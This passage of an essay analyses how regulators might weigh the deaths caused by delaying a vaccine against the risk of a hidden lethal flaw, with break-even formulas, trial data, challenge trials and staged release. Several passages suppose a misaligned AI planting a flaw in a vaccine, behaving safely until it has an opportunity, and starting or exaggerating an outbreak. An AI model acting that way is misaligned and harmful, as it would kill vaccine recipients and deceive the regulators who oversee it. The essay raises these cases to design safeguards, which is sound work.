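In the journal version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

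The 27.9% rate is high because it weighs the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Once a trial is over, approval does less expected harm than rejection if the chance that the drug is bad is below severity ÷ (severity + 0.07). For pancreatic cancer, that limit is 91% (0.71 ÷ 0.78), because dying patients lose little by trying a useless drug. For prostate cancer, it is 42%.

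These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.07, which is an average for ordinary medicine. If a bad drug killed everyone who took it, its harm would be 1, and the limits would fall to 42% for pancreatic cancer and 5% for prostate cancer. The method also concerns people who are already ill. A vaccine goes mostly to people who would have escaped serious illness anyway, so withholding it does less harm per person.

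FDA has moved only part of the way towards this approach. In January 2026, it published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, in drug trials. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that these methods let researchers estimate the chance that a treatment works. Regulators would still need to decide how bad each error is. A statistics blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes that the draft's first proposed method for designing a trial is still to calibrate it to a false-positive rate.

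### When the infection is spreading

In 2020, Lo and three other colleagues extended the method to epidemics. Because infected people infect others, the number of people a delayed product fails to protect can grow during the trial. In their model, a faster-spreading and deadlier disease justifies a smaller trial and a higher false-approval rate. For a disease like COVID-19, in which each patient infects two others and one person in 1,000 is infected at the start, the best false-approval rate was 7.1% for a drug and 13.6% for a vaccine. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, which Lo co-directs, the paper shows that approval standards should also vary with what governments do about the epidemic. A lockdown that slows the spread, for example, reduces the harm of waiting for better evidence.

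### A break-even calculation

Lo's thresholds apply to useless products with ordinary side effects. A hidden flaw in an AI-designed vaccine could do far more harm, particularly if the AI put it there on purpose.

Suppose an AI-designed vaccine has done well in early trials, and the regulator could test it for another 60 days. Each day, the disease kills 500 people whom the vaccine would have saved, so the delay would lead to 30,000 deaths. If the regulator releases the vaccine now, 100 million people will take it. If a hidden flaw would kill all of them, releasing it now causes more expected deaths than waiting when the chance of such a flaw exceeds 30,000 ÷ 100 million, which is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

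This assumes that the extra tests would certainly reveal the flaw. More generally, the break-even probability is:

D ÷ (N × f × d)

Here D is the number of deaths from waiting, N is the number of people who would take the vaccine, f is the share of them that the flaw would kill, and d is the chance that the extra tests would reveal the flaw.

| Share of recipients the flaw would kill | Deaths if the flaw exists | Break-even if testing always finds it | Break-even if testing finds it one time in ten |
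|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | None: release is better | None: release is better |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 30% | None: release is better |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 3% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Everyone | 100 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Releasing a vaccine with an ordinary, rare harm would cause far fewer deaths than waiting. Even if the regulator knew that the vaccine would kill one person in 100,000, releasing it would cause 1,000 deaths, while waiting would cause 30,000.

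The number of deaths caused by waiting also depends on whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. If daily deaths doubled every 20 days, a 60-day wait would cause about 101,000 deaths, and the break-even for the flaw that kills everyone would rise to 0.1%. If daily deaths halved every 20 days, the wait would cause about 12,600 deaths, and the break-even would fall to 0.013%.

Officials can estimate the deaths from waiting reasonably well, but whether to wait depends far more on how bad the worst flaw could be and how likely it is. That probability is hard to measure. By the rule of three, regulators would need to see 10,000 comparable vaccines without a lethal flaw to put the 95% upper limit at 0.03%, and no vaccine with an antigen from a generative model has yet been in general use. Even a long safety record would mainly be evidence against accidental flaws, because a misaligned AI could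 design safe vaccines until it had a good opportunity to cause harm. Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a harmful vaccine would have failed it.

Averaging expert opinions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a lethal flaw at one in a million, and another puts it at one in 100. The first would release the vaccine and the second would wait. If the regulator thinks there is just a 3% chance that the second expert is right, the combined estimate is about three in 10,000. So the more worried expert's estimate will usually decide the matter unless the regulator has good reason to dismiss it almost completely.

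### When to stop waiting

This reasoning could lead to endless delay. If the regulator still can't put the chance of a lethal flaw below 0.03% after 60 days, the same calculation seems to justify another 60 days. Almost anyone can describe a disaster that is hard to rule out at odds of one in several thousand, so the same argument could be made against every new medicine.

A delay should be judged only by how much it lowers the chance of disaster. With 500 deaths a day and 100 million people at risk, another day of testing is worthwhile only if it is expected to lower that chance by at least one in 200,000 (500 ÷ 100 million). Once the informative tests are finished, waiting longer does not meet that standard, even if people are still worried. A 60-day wait also does not protect against a harm that no test could reveal for two years.

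The regulator then has to choose between releasing the vaccine and abandoning it. If the vaccine would save 500 people a day for a year, abandoning it would lead to 182,500 deaths. Releasing it would be better if the chance of a flaw that kills everyone were below about 0.18%. Above that, it would be better to look for another vaccine.

Another objection is that the pandemic may be catastrophic, especially if someone engineered the virus. If the vaccine could prevent 50,000 deaths a day, waiting 60 days would result in three million deaths, and the break-even would rise to 3%. If half the population would otherwise die, a vaccine with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone who took it would still be the better choice.

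This is a good argument for having a lower standard ready for an extreme emergency, but the danger from the disease has to be real and well measured. A misaligned AI that could plant a flaw in a vaccine might also be able to start an outbreak or exaggerate one, so the emergency could be a reason for more suspicion. This is speculative, but governments can prepare for it by having people count cases and deaths without relying on the AI. They can also make waiting less harmful by using air filters and other measures to reduce the spread.

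### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, investigators give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. They don't have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally, so they need far fewer volunteers.

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed human challenge trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers would first find a dose of virus that infects most unvaccinated people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then test the vaccine in about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45, who would stay in isolation and receive the best available care. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people would receive it in an ordinary trial to check its short-term safety.

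Eyal and colleagues argue that the volunteers' consent justifies the risk, much as it does for people who donate a kidney. They would also reduce the added risk by recruiting people who were likely to catch the virus anyway. Some scientists reply that the death of even one healthy volunteer would be unconscionable. But if the trial brought a good vaccine forward by a month, rejecting it for that reason would mean accepting thousands of other deaths to avoid the death of one person who had agreed to the risk.

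It is less certain to make the vaccine available sooner. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated several kinds of trial for a vaccine that prevents half of infections. The table shows one scenario, in which people reduce their contacts when deaths rise and 10 million Americans a day can be vaccinated after approval.

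| Trial design | US deaths prevented by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trial with six months of follow-up | 3,026 |
| Trial that can stop early if the vaccine works | 25,924 |
| Challenge trial, 30 days to set up | 34,411 |
| Challenge trial, 90 days to set up | 17,633 |

In the simulation, letting an ordinary trial stop early prevented about 23,000 more deaths, and a quick challenge trial prevented only about 8,000 beyond that. A challenge trial that took 90 days to set up did worse than the ordinary trial that could stop early. The simulation assumes the vaccine's side effects are negligible, so it can't show how to weigh speed against the risk of a hidden flaw.

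Real trials were faster than the simulated ones. The quickest challenge trial in the model led to approval after 221 days, including 120 days to prepare and review the application. Moderna's large trial and the FDA's review took only 144 days in total because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccine was much better than the simulated one.

Nobody tested the first COVID-19 vaccines in human challenge studies. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (Wagstaffe, Ascough and Openshaw, 2025) describes a British study in 2021 as the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that the study enrolled 36 unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 30 and examined infection rather than a vaccine. Several vaccines were already in use by then.

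Challenge trials are most useful when natural infections are too rare for an ordinary trial. A field trial of a paratyphoid vaccine would need more than 100,000 people, according to Wagstaffe and colleagues. Investigators in a recent challenge trial infected just 73 volunteers and estimated that a vaccine against Shigella, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, gave 89% protection (Cincinnati Children's, *Clinical Trial of Shigella Vaccine Shows 89% Protection*, 2026).

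Human challenge trials can also reveal vaccine-enhanced disease, because every vaccinated volunteer is exposed to the germ. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers who received an experimental dengue vaccine and then a weakened dengue virus unexpectedly had worse symptoms than unvaccinated volunteers. Eyal and colleagues suggest infecting small groups one after another, so that investigators could stop at the first strong sign of enhanced disease.

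But regulators don't yet accept dengue challenge data as a basis for approval, and the infections are sometimes more severe than planned. In Thailand, investigators used a weakened virus that they expected to cause little more than a rash, but four of the first five volunteers developed symptoms of dengue. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* points out that in earlier challenge trials with bacteria, doctors could cure the volunteers with antibiotics. A new and deadly virus might have no treatment, which would make a challenge trial hard to justify.

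Challenge trials are also too small to rule out rare harms, and their results in young, healthy volunteers reveal little about the risks to older people. One could show within weeks that a vaccine works, but regulators would still need a larger group, followed for longer, to look for a hidden flaw.

### Releasing the vaccine to those at highest risk first

The break-even probability is higher for people who are more likely to die of the disease. In the earlier example, suppose that one million of the 100 million people are frail and elderly and would account for 10,000 of the 30,000 deaths from waiting. Each of them has a 1% chance of dying during the wait, so early vaccination is worthwhile for them if the chance of a flaw that kills everyone vaccinated is below 1%. For the other 99 million, the limit is about 0.02%.

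If the chance of such a flaw is 0.1%, neither a simple yes nor a simple no is best:

| Decision | Expected deaths from the vaccine | Deaths from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Make everyone wait | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Release to the million at highest risk | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

This again assumes that 60 days of testing would reveal the flaw. Close follow-up of the first million recipients would make detection more likely, although it might miss a harm that affects only younger people. The first recipients bear the risk of an unknown flaw but also have the most to gain, so the arrangement is fair if they can refuse without losing their place in line for a later vaccine.

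### Paying for a second vaccine

A government can also limit the damage from a hidden flaw by using two unrelated vaccines. Suppose the AI-designed vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, and one designed by people using older methods prevents 70%. If half the population received the weaker vaccine, about 3,300 more people would die of the disease over 60 days, roughly a ninth of the deaths that making everyone wait would cause. But a lethal flaw in the AI-designed vaccine could then kill at most 50 million people instead of 100 million.

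If the older vaccine has no comparable flaw, this exchange is worthwhile once the chance of a lethal flaw in the AI's vaccine exceeds about 0.007% (3,300 ÷ 50 million). The case for hedging is stronger than this calculation suggests, because losing everyone would be more than twice as bad as losing half. A society that still has doctors, farmers and engineers can care for the survivors and rebuild.

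For the second vaccine to be ready in time, governments would need to pay for its factories and trials before knowing whether they would need it. Testing the vaccines together would reduce the cost. Berry and colleagues calculate that a single trial of five vaccines with a shared control group would need 40% fewer volunteers than five separate trials, because it would have six groups instead of ten.

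A mix would be particularly valuable among health workers, who are usually among the first to be vaccinated. Each hospital could divide its staff between the two vaccines, so that a flaw in one would not leave all of its nurses unable to work just as patients began to arrive.
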